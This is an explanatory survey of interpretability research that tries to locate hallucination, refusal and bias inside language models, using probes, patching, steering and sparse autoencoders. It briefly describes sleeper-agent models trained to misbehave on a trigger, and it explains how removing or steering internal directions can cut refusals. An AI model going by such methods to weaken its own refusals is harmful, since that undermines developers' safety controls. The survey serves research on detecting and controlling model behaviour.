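# Locating hallucination, harmful compliance and bias inside language models: what has and has not been found

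## What counts as locating a behaviour inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Its developers choose the training data and procedure, but nobody writes down the rules the finished network follows when it answers a question or refuses a request. Those rules are implicit in billions of learned numbers, called parameters. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the computation these parameters carry out and try to connect it to what the model writes.

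Localising a behaviour means showing that it depends on particular components of the network rather than on many interchangeable ones. Researchers have tried to localise three behaviours that developers would like to remove. Hallucination is a fluent but false or unsupported answer, given when the model could have declined. Harmful compliance is real help with a dangerous request that developers trained the model to refuse. The opposite fault, over-refusal, is refusing a harmless request. Social bias is a difference in output caused by a demographic cue, such as a name or a pronoun, that should not matter to the task.

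The proposed locations range from small sets of "hallucination neurons" to a single "refusal direction". Most of the evidence comes from open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, which anyone can download. The work requires reading and overwriting the numbers a model computes as it runs. Outsiders cannot do this with the leading commercial systems, and results from open models may not hold for them.

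### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each token a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes two updates, first in an attention block and then in a feed-forward block (or MLP, for multi-layer perceptron), and adds both to the vector:

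x → x + attention output + feed-forward output

The residual stream is the running vector x at each token position, which every layer reads from and adds to. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the stream at any depth as the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier components have added. Because the contributions add up, researchers can remove one or replace it with another and see what changes later in the model.

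An attention block contains many heads working in parallel. Each head moves information from earlier token positions to later ones. It computes how much weight the current position should give each earlier position, then copies over a transformed version of the vectors there. Induction heads are the standard example. In the sequence A B C A B, an induction head attends from the second B to the C after the first B, which raises the probability that the model writes C next.

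A feed-forward block works on each position separately, and its units are called neurons. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a neuron as a pair of weight vectors, a key k and a value v. The key determines how strongly the neuron responds to the current stream x. The strength of the response is s = σ(k·x), where σ is a fixed nonlinear function, and the neuron adds s·v to the stream. The number s is the neuron's activation. The numbers that other components produce on a given input are also called activations.

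A single neuron often responds strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more properties than it has dimensions by using vectors that are nearly at right angles to one another. Barez and colleagues treat superposition as a hypothesis, since neurons can come to respond to several concepts even when the network has neurons to spare. The idea has nonetheless led researchers to shift their focus from neurons towards directions. A direction is a vector d in the space of activations that researchers take to stand for one property, and the projection d·x of an activation vector x measures how strongly that property is present. Some properties cannot be captured by a single direction, so this linear picture is a working approximation.

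A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding many directions at once without labels. It is a small separate network that learns to rebuild an activation from a large stock of learned directions, using only a few of them at a time:

x ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₙfₙ + b

Here the f's are feature directions, the a's are feature strengths, and b is a constant bias vector. Nearly all the strengths are zero on any one input. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty, λ(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|), that pushes most strengths to zero. According to Zhang and colleagues, there are usually 16 to 128 times as many features as the stream has dimensions. Researchers then look at the texts on which a feature is most active and name the feature, for example "food".

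A feature's name can be misleading. For example, a feature that appears to mark words beginning with S may not activate on "short", because a more specific feature for "short" has absorbed part of its direction. When researchers train the same sparse autoencoder (SAE) twice from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the features match, according to Barez and colleagues. A set of SAE features is therefore one workable way to break down an activation, and other sets may reconstruct it just as well.

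### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations while the model stays fixed. The simplest probe computes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it into a probability, p = σ(w·x + c). Given a few thousand activations labelled "the answer was right" or "the answer was wrong", training finds the weights w that best separate the two groups. A sparse probe is trained with an extra penalty on its weights, so that it relies on only a few neurons.

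Researchers usually score such a detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A detector of wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.80 scores a random wrong answer above a random right one 80% of the time. AUROC does not depend on the threshold for flagging an answer. It also does not depend on how common errors are, so a detector with a high AUROC can still produce many false alarms where errors are rare.

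Difference in means needs no classifier. Researchers average the activations over one set of inputs, average them over another, and subtract:

d = mean of x on set A − mean of x on set B

The result is a direction. Projecting new activations onto it gives a detector, and adding the direction to activations can change what the model does.

Probes and differences in means only read. Activation patching intervenes: researchers copy an activation from one run into another and see whether the output changes. They choose a number M that summarises the output, for example how strongly the model favours one answer over another, and compute

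effect = M(original run) − M(run with the activation replaced)

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the procedure with causal tracing, a form of patching that Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022 to locate facts. In their example, the model correctly completes a sentence about the Space Needle's location with "Seattle". The experimenters add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" falls sharply. They then restore the clean activation at one layer and one token position, leaving the rest of the run corrupted, and measure how much of the lost probability returns. They repeat this for every layer and position to map where restoration has the most effect. In the original experiments, the map highlighted feed-forward blocks at the subject's tokens and, later in the network, attention at the last token.

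Ablation removes a component or direction and measures what changes. Researchers set a neuron or head to zero, or to its average value over many texts. To remove a direction d, they subtract the part of the stream that lies along it:

x → x − (d·x / d·d) d

Steering pushes the activation instead of deleting part of it. While the model is generating, researchers add a multiple of a direction to the stream,

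x → x + αd

where α sets the strength and its sign sets which way the push goes. They can also steer by scaling, for instance by multiplying a neuron's activation by three. The strength has to suit the model and the layer: a small α may do nothing, and a very large one tends to wreck the text altogether.

An attribution graph traces how features influence one another on a single prompt. To draw one, researchers build a substitute model in which sparse features replace the feed-forward blocks. The features usually come from cross-layer transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a block's output and can feed several later layers. Researchers hold the attention patterns fixed at their values from the original run and add correction terms so that the substitute reproduces the original model's activations on that prompt exactly. The interactions between features are then close to linear, and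 the strength of an arrow from one feature to another is the amount the first contributes directly to the second's input. However, the graph describes the substitute, and the correction terms hide how much it differs from the original. When every feed-forward block in one 18-layer network was replaced without corrections, the substitute's top prediction matched the original's on only about half of the prompts. Researchers can use the graph to choose which features to intervene on, but they have to intervene in the original model.

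Graphs of this kind are a type of circuit, which is a set of components and the connections between them. Several automatic methods search a network for the circuit behind a task, most of them by estimating the effect of patching each connection.

### Measuring the three behaviours

None of these tools produces a result until somebody has turned the behaviour into a number.

To measure hallucination, researchers ask the model questions with known answers and sort its replies into right, wrong and declined. They must report wrong answers and refusals together, because a model that declines every question never hallucinates. Some tests use questions about people or things that do not exist, where declining is the only correct reply and any confident detail counts as an error.

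To measure harmful compliance, researchers give a model the same set of dangerous requests before and after an intervention. A human or a second language model judges whether each reply gives real help, and the compliance rate is the share of replies that do. A simpler method searches for stock phrases of apology and counts every reply without one as compliance. This method is unreliable in intervention experiments because a model damaged by the intervention may produce nonsense, which would be counted as compliance. To measure over-refusal, researchers also count how often the model refuses harmless requests, some of them with alarming wording.

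Social bias is measurable because researchers can hold everything else constant. They write each text in two versions that differ only in a name or a pronoun, run both, and average the difference:

bias = average of [output on version 1 − output on version 2]

The output may be the probability of the next word (such as "he" or "she" after a sentence about a nurse), a score for a job application, or a recommended treatment. When the differences in output are averaged, those in opposite directions cancel, so a bias near zero can hide large differences on individual texts. Some studies also average the absolute differences. Names also suggest age and class, which is a reason to use many names for each group.

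### Four claims of rising strength

Saying where a behaviour "is" in a model can mean any of several things. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the kind of evidence behind each. About half could be read as claiming more than the method supported. They attribute this more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings, and their count depends on a judgement about what verbs such as "encodes" commonly imply.

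Their remedy borrows from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who arranged causal questions on a ladder. The lowest rung covers associations, the next covers the effects of interventions, and the top covers what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung does not support claims on a higher one. For work on hallucination, harmful compliance and bias, it helps to use a slightly different division into four claims: that a component predicts the behaviour, that changing it changes the behaviour, that this particular component is responsible for the behaviour, and that it can be used to control the behaviour.

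Prediction is the easiest to establish. Researchers test it on held-out data, meaning examples not used to train the probe or choose the component, and preferably drawn from a different source. They can also train an identical probe on randomly assigned labels. If it does nearly as well, the first probe's success reflects its capacity to memorise. Even a clean result establishes only that the information is present in the activations. Later layers may not use it, and the probe may have found something that merely accompanies the behaviour, such as the difficulty of the question.

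A detector can also be very accurate without picking out anything special inside the model. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. The experimenters asked whether the model was doing something dangerous, then built a direction by subtracting the activations for "no" from those for "yes". This direction detected triggered misbehaviour with an AUROC above 0.99. They suggested that it worked because triggered and untriggered activations lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them. If so, the detector can still serve as an alarm, but its accuracy doesn't show which direction the model uses.

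Showing that a component causally influences a behaviour requires intervening on it and comparing the result with a baseline. Almost any damage to a network alters its output somewhat, so a drop in wrong answers after researchers zero fifty chosen neurons means little until they have also zeroed several random sets of fifty. For steering, the equivalent baseline is a random direction of the same length. If the chosen components have a larger effect than the random ones, the experiment shows only that this intervention, at this strength, shifts the behaviour on these prompts. In the case of refusal, Joshi and colleagues would accept the claim that intervening at a layer changes how often the model refuses under the tested conditions, but not the claim that the layer holds *the* refusal mechanism.

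Saying that a component "causes" a behaviour can also mean either that it is necessary or that it is sufficient. A component is necessary if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when researchers overwrite everything else with activations from a reference run. A component can be sufficient without being necessary if another route through the network can also produce the behaviour. Barez and colleagues also check specificity by dividing the size of the effect on the target behaviour by the summed sizes of the effects on all behaviours tested, including the target. A component that lowers hallucination by making the model worse at everything scores poorly.

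To say that a component is the particular one responsible is to make a claim about its rivals. One part of the test is resampling. Researchers repeat the whole search on fresh samples of the same kind of data and check whether it returns the same components, usually with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items two sets share by the number that appear in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

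The score ranges from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets. If two searches each return ten neurons and five are shared, the score is 5/15, or 0.33.

EAP-IG, a standard circuit-search method that ranks connections by their estimated patching effect, returns significantly different circuits when researchers redraw the dataset from the same distribution. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) tests a more stable variant on four small models by drawing four samples of 1,000 examples from a pool of about 10,000 and comparing the resulting circuits pair by pair. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, includes a similar check with three resamples. These checks measure only the instability that comes from redrawing the data. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) distinguishes this from sensitivity to reasonable choices of method,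 such as how to construct the corrupted input.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits extracted from the same band of inputs overlapped more, on average, than circuits from different bands. But for a randomly chosen pair of each kind, the same-band pair had the higher overlap only 65 to 85 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Someone who extracts one circuit per condition and compares them could therefore easily get the ordering backwards. Unstable circuits can still be informative. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which covers one model and one task, discovered circuits were more stable than random circuits of the same size, with instability scores of 0.27 and 0.42 respectively.

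Stability alone would not show that a component is unique, since a search could keep returning one of two equally good components for some trivial reason. So the other part of the test is to look for substitutes directly. Researchers can exclude the chosen component and repeat the search to see whether it finds an equally good one, or ablate the suspected substitutes one at a time and then together. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) makes the same distinction between detecting a behaviour, influencing it and localising it uniquely.

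Finally, control means changing the behaviour reliably on new inputs without damaging other abilities. The new inputs should differ from those used in the search in ways that matter in practice, such as reworded requests, other subjects and deliberate attempts to get round the intervention. Researchers should measure side effects on unrelated tasks and check whether the intervention causes the opposite fault. For example, they should report how often a model refuses harmless requests after an intervention against harmful compliance, and how many correct answers it loses after one against hallucination. Barez and colleagues warn that even a causally validated mechanism does not guarantee reliable control, partly because other components can compensate for a missing one.

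Developers can control a behaviour without finding the component responsible for it. A steering direction might work well across many inputs even if a dozen other directions in the model would work just as well. That may be enough for a developer who only wants fewer dangerous answers, but it is less satisfactory for one who wants assurance that the behaviour will not return through a different mechanism.

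### An invented example with two neurons

Suppose a model has two neurons, A and B, that both tend to be active when it is about to give a wrong answer. In this invented example, their activations correlate at 0.95, both among right answers and among wrong ones, and each neuron alone detects errors with an AUROC of 0.80.

Using both neurons hardly helps. If the activations follow bell curves of equal width, the best combination of the two reaches an AUROC of about 0.803, because B carries nearly the same information as A. A sparse probe is penalised for the weights it uses, so it tends to keep one neuron and drop the other, and which one it keeps depends on the sample. If A separates the errors slightly better in the first thousand questions, the probe picks A, but it may pick B on a different thousand. The two probes perform equally well on held-out questions even though the Jaccard overlap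 between their selections is zero.

The same thing happens on a larger scale. If there are ten such pairs and a probe keeps one neuron from each, effectively at random, two runs will agree on about five neurons. They will select about fifteen different neurons between them, so the overlap is about 0.33, while every performance figure stays the same. A researcher who ran the search once would publish a list of ten neurons without knowing that the other ten would have worked equally well.

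Now suppose that a later part of the network responds whenever either A or B is active, and that its response makes the model answer instead of declining. The researcher asks 100 questions and sets neurons to zero:

| Neurons set to zero | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Two random neurons | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| A | 50 | 39 | 11 |
| B | 49 | 39 | 12 |
| A and B | 40 | 22 | 38 |

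Ablating A removes only one of the 40 wrong answers. On its own, that row suggests that A predicts errors without helping to cause them, and the result would be much the same if nothing later in the network used A. Only the last row distinguishes that case from one in which A does contribute. Ablating both neurons reduces wrong answers from 40 to 22, while zeroing two random neurons changes nothing. The pair has a causal influence that neither neuron shows alone, so it would be a mistake to name A as the location of the behaviour, whichever probe had found it. Naming the pair would be safer, provided that no third neuron is found to play the same role.

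Ablating the two neurons has mixed results as a way to control errors. It raises accuracy among the questions the model answers from 56 to 65 per cent, but it also loses ten of the fifty correct answers. The neurons seem to be part of what makes the model answer at all, right or wrong, more than a source of errors. A developer might accept this trade-off in a medical assistant but not in a search tool, and in either case would first have to repeat the test on questions outside the original hundred.

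## Features that tell known names from unknown ones

When someone asks a language model where an obscure basketball player was born, the model can decline or invent a birthplace. To decline in the right cases, it needs an internal signal that separates names it can recall facts about from names it cannot. Researchers have found such signals in several models, but it is less clear whether the signals cause a model to decline or are only correlated with declining.

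In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues searched for the signal among the SAE features of Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model with 26 layers. They used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 2 models, and repeated much of the work on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

### From labelled names to two features

The researchers took the names of about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts, along with attributes such as a film's director or a city's country. They had the model complete sentences like "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They counted a name as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. These labels are approximate, because a model may output the right genre for a song it has learned nothing about,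 or may have learned other facts about a player but not the few that Wikidata lists.

For each feature, the researchers recorded whether it was active at the last token of the name, the first point at which the model has read the whole name. A feature's separation score for unknown names is

s = (share of unknown names on which it is active) − (share of known names on which it is active)

The score for known names is the same difference with the sign reversed. A score of 1 means the feature is active on every name of one kind and none of the other. The best scores rise through the early layers, peak around layer 9 and then level off.

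A feature could score well just by responding to obscure film titles, so the researchers computed separate scores for players, films, cities and songs, and ranked each feature by its lowest score. A feature that scored 0.9 on players and 0.1 on songs would rank below one that scored 0.5 on all four types. They also excluded features that were active on more than 2% of tokens in ordinary text. The top-ranked remaining features were one for known names, at layer 13, and one for unknown names, at layer 15. The known-name feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the unknown-name feature is active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

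Unfamiliar names also tend to contain tokens that are hard to predict, so the features might only be responding to unpredictable tokens. On a large sample of web text, Ferrando and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.07 at most) between a feature's activation and the probability the model had given to the token. This is evidence against that explanation, but it is not conclusive, because both features are active on fewer than 1% of tokens in Gemma 2 2B, which limits how high the correlation could be. They also tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-name feature was active on 53% of the titles and the known-name feature on 6%. The difference is in the expected direction, but the unknown-name feature was inactive on almost half of the titles, even though the songs were very probably absent from the model's training data.

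The two features are useful but far from perfect detectors. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, measured AUROCs of 0.87 for the known-name feature and 0.75 for the unknown-name feature on 800 held-out names.

### Pushing a model to decline

The SAEs come from the base version of Gemma 2, which Google had trained only to predict text. The steering experiments used the chat version, which Google had also trained to decline some questions it could not answer. If the features worked there too, that would suggest chat training used a signal that already existed in the base model.

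Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat model 100 questions about unknown names and searched its replies for stock refusal phrases. They added a feature's direction to the residual stream at the last token of the name and at the tokens marking the end of the user's message. The strength α was between 400 and 550, about twice the length of the stream vector.

Steering with the unknown-name feature made the model decline nearly every question, for all four types of name. In one example, it declined to answer about a famous basketball player. Steering with the known-name feature lowered the refusal rate only slightly, although in another example it led the model to invent details about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player. The researchers also removed the unknown-name direction from every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream, so that no component could add to that direction. Refusals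 then fell sharply. They used ten random features as a baseline for the steering but not for this removal.

The effect of steering depended on its strength, α, and steering did not always produce a refusal. Without steering, the model gave Berlin as the birthplace of Leo Barnhorst, a player unknown to it. At α = 200, it replied that it had no access to such information. At 500, which was within the range the researchers chose, it described Barnhorst as a professional soccer player, and at 1,100 it produced a stray instruction about baseball.

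The effects were in the same direction but smaller in two larger models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, except that the known-name feature did not reduce refusals in Llama.

Ferrando and colleagues also proposed how the features might work. To answer a question about a player, the model has to move facts from the player's name to the position where it writes the answer. Certain attention heads in layers 18 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B do this. For example, given the name Kawhi Leonard, they raise the probability of "NBA" and "Clippers". These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. At a milder strength, α = 100, adding the unknown-name feature reduced attention to known names, and adding the known-name feature increased attention to unknown names.

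The team compared these shifts with those from ten random features. The known-name feature had a significantly larger effect than all ten in both Gemma models and than seven of the ten in Llama. The unknown-name feature had a larger effect than nine in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama, but only one in Gemma 2 9B, where the second-best candidate did better. If the model attends less to an unfamiliar name, fewer facts would reach the end of the prompt, leaving the model less to answer with. However, the attention tests used sentence completions and the refusal tests used questions, so the results do not show that reduced attention makes the chat model decline.

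### A default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller commercial models. The researchers drew attribution graphs for single prompts. One prompt asked which sport Michael Batkin plays. Haiku, which does not recognise the name, apologised and declined to answer. In the graph, features that are active in any exchange between a user and the assistant fed into a group of "can't answer" features, so declining seems to be the default. A group of "unknown name" features strengthened this default, and they seem to be active for any name unless something suppresses them.

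When the prompt asked about Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activated a group of "known answer" features. These suppressed the "can't answer" features, and Haiku replied "Basketball". In this account, the model answers mainly because the signal for a known name switches off a refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, by contrast, adding the known-name feature had only a slight effect, while adding the unknown-name feature had a large one. Haiku and Gemma may work differently, but the two teams also used different kinds of features and interventions.

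Some of Anthropic's interventions fitted the account. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the same features on the Jordan prompt, it sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical", as if the question had no definite answer. But activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan prompt did not make the model decline. The interventions that worked also had to be much stronger than the features' activations on the original prompts, which the researchers took as a sign that they had captured only part of the mechanism.

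The same features may explain one natural hallucination. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gave the title of a famous paper he did not write. Several "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers strongly suppressed these features, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually declined. For Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, the "known answer" features were inactive and the model declined without intervention. Haiku apparently recognised Karpathy's name and answered as if it also had information about his papers. A safeguard that depends on recognising names may therefore do little to prevent false statements about famous people.

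These findings come from a handful of prompts, with features that the researchers grouped by hand, and they include no refusal rates.

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a signal of whether an answer would be right, rather than whether the name was familiar. Among questions that Gemma 2B, an older model, answered, the best feature separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, that feature is active on passages about unknown or undisclosed facts, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation.

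Even among names that are all unfamiliar, models decline some questions and invent answers to others. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, asked four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters about invented names, with 200 questions for each of 15 relations. A relation is a kind of fact, such as a star's constellation or a company's chief executive. Using real examples, they fitted a linear map for each relation from the model's vector s for the subject to its vector o for the correct answer:

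o ≈ Ws + b

They then measured how much closer the map brought subject vectors to answer vectors on examples not used to fit it. The better the map worked for a relation, the more often the models invented an answer about a made-up name, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. The map works well for a star's constellation or a landmark's country and less well for a company's chief executive.

Lu and colleagues suggest that a good map lets a model give a plausible answer of the right type without having stored the fact. They have not tested this by intervening, and 15 relations are a small sample. Still, the pattern is hard to explain by name recognition alone, because every relation was tested with invented names.

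### Detecting invented names without controlling the answer

Pushing a model's activations along a feature or direction that detects unknown names might make the model decline to answer. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) tested this on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*. They used 50 questions about invented things, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", and 50 about real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two sets with an AUROC of 1.000.

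This task was easier than separating the Wikidata names, because "Norlandia" looks invented, whereas the unknown players and songs in Wikidata are mostly real. A probe could therefore have relied partly on spelling. Galeone and colleagues respond that one attention head also separated obscure real names from common ones, with an AUROC of 0.993.

The signals that detected invented names were poor at controlling whether the model declined to answer. One SAE feature at layer 22 was active on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones. Multiplying its activation by up to 50 did not change how often the model declined, and the model answered two fewer questions about real things correctly. Ablating the 500 neurons at layer 15 that best separated the two sets had no effect either. The difference in means between invented and real names told them apart perfectly, but adding it made the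 model decline less often.

Galeone and colleagues then measured the angle between a direction that detects and a direction that produces refusals. The cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b is

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The researchers built both directions from the model's output weights, which contain one vector for every token in the vocabulary. The more the final stream points along a token's vector, the more probable that token becomes. For the detection direction, they averaged the vectors of cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" and subtracted the average for confident ones such as "Paris". For the refusal direction, they averaged the vectors of words such as "cannot" and subtracted the average for words such as "Yes". The cosine between the two directions was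 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. Across four models from three families, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.20.

Unrelated directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.02, so Galeone and colleagues treat 0.12 as a weak but real alignment. But their word lists overlap. Both directions add the vector for "I" and subtract the one for "The", but one adds the vector for "It" and the other subtracts it. If the vectors for different words were all equally long and at right angles, these shared words alone would produce a cosine of 0.11. The value of 0.12, and its stability across models, may therefore come more from the lists than from the models. The difference in means, which does not depend on any word list, had a cosine of −0.06 with the refusal direction and so shows no sign of alignment.

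"Failed control" is too strong a description of one result. Adding the hand-picked detection direction at layers 20 to 25, with α = 15, cut invented answers to 100 questions from about 70% to about 40%, and the model still answered all 50 questions about real things. Galeone and colleagues tried to improve on this by turning the direction 15 degrees towards refusal:

d = cos 15° × (detection direction) + sin 15° × (the part of the refusal direction at right angles to it)

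They tested the new direction on another 115 questions. Refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for subtler inventions, such as a plausible-sounding treaty. The model wrongly declined only one of 55 questions about real things. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the rotation, because this test compared the rotated direction only with no intervention. In a preliminary test on 20 invented names, every angle from 0 to 90 degrees gave refusal rates between 80% and 90%.

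Galeone and colleagues found that the cosine does not predict which behaviours can be steered. For comparison, they studied whether the model wraps computer-readable output in code markers. Steering with one direction built from output weights removed the markers every time, although that direction was nearly at right angles to one computed from activations for the same behaviour. A behaviour can therefore be easy to steer even when the cosine is low. The cosine also does not predict what a model does without intervention. Llama 3.2 1B had a cosine of 0.20 and declined every question about an invented name, while Gemma 2 2B usually made something up.

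A replication on a much larger model also found that features could detect unknown names but not usefully control the model's behavior. Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, trained an SAE on Qwen3.6-27B and found a feature that separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.81. An ordinary linear probe reached 0.89, a difference within the margin of error. Steering with the single feature did not make the model better at choosing when to decline. Ablating 200 features had a much larger effect than ablating 200 random ones, but it made answers about known names worse. Wrong answers rose from 62% to 77% and correct ones fell from 8% to zero, as judged by another model.

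### Why nearly the same model gives opposite results

The interventions in these three studies used the same model, Gemma 2 2B, but had little else in common. Ferrando and colleagues used one SAE feature to make the model decline almost everything, while Galeone and colleagues got no response from another. Che and Li repeated the original steering on 400 new questions, then varied the strength and the tokens.

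| Source | Intervention on Gemma 2 2B | Layers | Strength | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrando and colleagues | Unknown-name feature, from the name to the end of the prompt | 15 | α = 400–550, about twice the stream's length | Declined nearly all questions |
| Che and Li | The same | 15 | α = 400 | Declined 79%, up from 33% |
| Che and Li | Unknown-name feature, last token of the name only | 15 | Set to about 118, far above its natural range | Declined 49%, up from 37% |
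| Che and Li | Unknown-name feature, last token of the name only | 15 | Set to about 15.5, within its natural range | Declined 38.5%, up from 37% |
| Galeone and colleagues | A different SAE feature | 22 | Up to 50 times its activation | No change in refusals |
| Galeone and colleagues | Hand-picked detection direction | 20–25 | α = 15, about a fifth of the stream's length | Invented answers fell from about 70% to 40% |

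Steering strength accounts for part of the difference. On 400 questions about unknown names, the unknown-name feature's value before the SAE's threshold had a median of 4.8 and never exceeded 31.7. The published steering raised it to about 118. A value that high can activate later components that respond to the direction only at extremes never reached in normal use. When the feature was set to a high but natural value, the refusal rate rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which was within the margin of error.

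The effect also depends on which tokens are changed. Raising the feature to 118 at the name alone added 12 points to the refusal rate, while raising it from the name to the end of the prompt added 46. So most of the published effect depended on changing tokens after the name, close to where the model starts its reply.

The feature at layer 22 may have had no effect because of its layer. The heads that Ferrando and colleagues found moving facts away from the name are in layers 18 and 20, so they have already run by layer 22, and a change there can't affect how much they attend to the name. Multiplying a feature's activation also differs from adding a fixed amount, because an inactive feature stays at zero and 50 times a small activation may still be a smaller change than the one at layer 15.

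The measured refusal rate also depended on the scoring method. Searching the steered replies for stock phrases, as in the original experiment, gave a rate of 92%, while using a language model to classify the same replies by meaning gave 79%.

The positive and negative steering results are therefore compatible. They show what happens under particular interventions, most of them artificial, but not whether the model relies on these features at their normal values.

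### Swapping natural values between questions

Che and Li designed a more direct test. They matched 148 questions about known names with 148 of the same type about unknown names. Without intervention, the model declined 41 more of the questions about unknown names. They then copied a feature's value from each question about an unknown name into its partner about a known name, and measured

share carried = (increase in refusals after copying) / (natural difference in refusals)

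The share would be 1 if the feature carried the whole signal. The researchers also copied values in the other direction, from known names to unknown ones, to see how much of the difference disappeared.

Copying the unknown-name feature's value into questions about known names reproduced 12% of the difference, or about 5 of the 41 refusals. The reverse swap removed 7%. For the known-name feature, the shares were 5% and 20%, respectively. None of the four results was distinguishable from zero, though with 148 pairs the test could have missed a modest effect.

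The method can find large effects where they exist. Setting a "refusal direction" to a natural value raised refusals by 29 points in the same model. In a much smaller model, a set of 147 grammar features accounted for about 95% of the difference between singular and plural verbs.

In another experiment, Che and Li tested a model on things that have both a common name and a rare one. For example, the model answered questions about the video game Battlefield Play4Free more accurately when they used its full name than when they used the abbreviation BFP4F. Across 500 such pairs, using the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying the entire residual stream from the last token of the common name to the last token of the rare one recovered 10.6 of those points. Copying only the known-name feature's value did not improve accuracy, so the information that helps the model answer is present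 at that token but is not carried by this feature.

An SAE might split one signal among many features, so that each carries only a little of it. Che and Li therefore repeated the swap with the plain difference in means between known and unknown names. In Gemma 2 2B, copying this direction in produced 0.27 of the difference, and removing it eliminated 0.61. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 0.89 and 0.07. Llama's direction is almost enough to make the model decline, but the model declines nearly as often without it. This would happen if other components carry the same information, as neurons A and B did in the invented example. Gemma depends more on its direction but also needs something else.

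The main remaining evidence for the original unknown-name feature is that refusals fell sharply when Ferrando and colleagues removed its direction from every weight matrix. Che and Li changed the feature at only one token and one layer. When they removed the refusal direction at one place, refusals fell by about 6 points, compared with 45 when they removed it everywhere. The unknown-name feature could similarly affect refusals at other tokens or layers.

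A test that could settle this would swap natural values at every token after the name and across several layers, using the same questions and the same judge. It would include the features from layers 15 and 22, with random directions of matching size as a baseline. If the unknown-name feature then accounted for most of the natural difference in refusals, the original interpretation would largely hold. If it still accounted for only a tenth, developers might find it useful for controlling refusals, but they would have to look elsewhere for what normally makes the model decline.

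## The search for hallucination neurons

Signals that separate known names from unknown ones cover only part of the problem, because a model can recognise a name and still get the facts wrong. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for a more general signal in the feed-forward neurons that are active while a model writes its answer. In six open models, they found that fewer than one neuron in a thousand was enough to tell many wrong answers from right ones. They call these H-neurons, for "hallucination-associated neurons", and argue that the neurons encode a broader tendency to comply with users. Later studies have mostly confirmed that such neurons can be used to detect errors, but give much less support to the idea that errors depend on these particular neurons.

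### From trivia answers to a short list of neurons

Gao and colleagues began with TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with short answers. They sampled ten answers to each question from the model and kept only the questions it got right all ten times or wrong all ten times, leaving out those it declined to answer. This gave them 2,000 consistent answers, 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong. They then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to mark the words that stated the answer, such as "Paris" in "The answer is Paris".

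For each neuron, the researchers measured its share of the output of its feed-forward block. A neuron with activation s and value vector v adds s·v to the residual stream, so at any token

share of neuron j = |sⱼvⱼ| / |s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + … + sₙvₙ|

where the bars stand for the length of a vector. The shares can add up to more than 1, because contributions partly cancel. This measure, known as CETT, gives little credit to a neuron that is very active but has a short value vector. The researchers averaged each neuron's share over the tokens of the answer and, separately, over all the other tokens in the reply.

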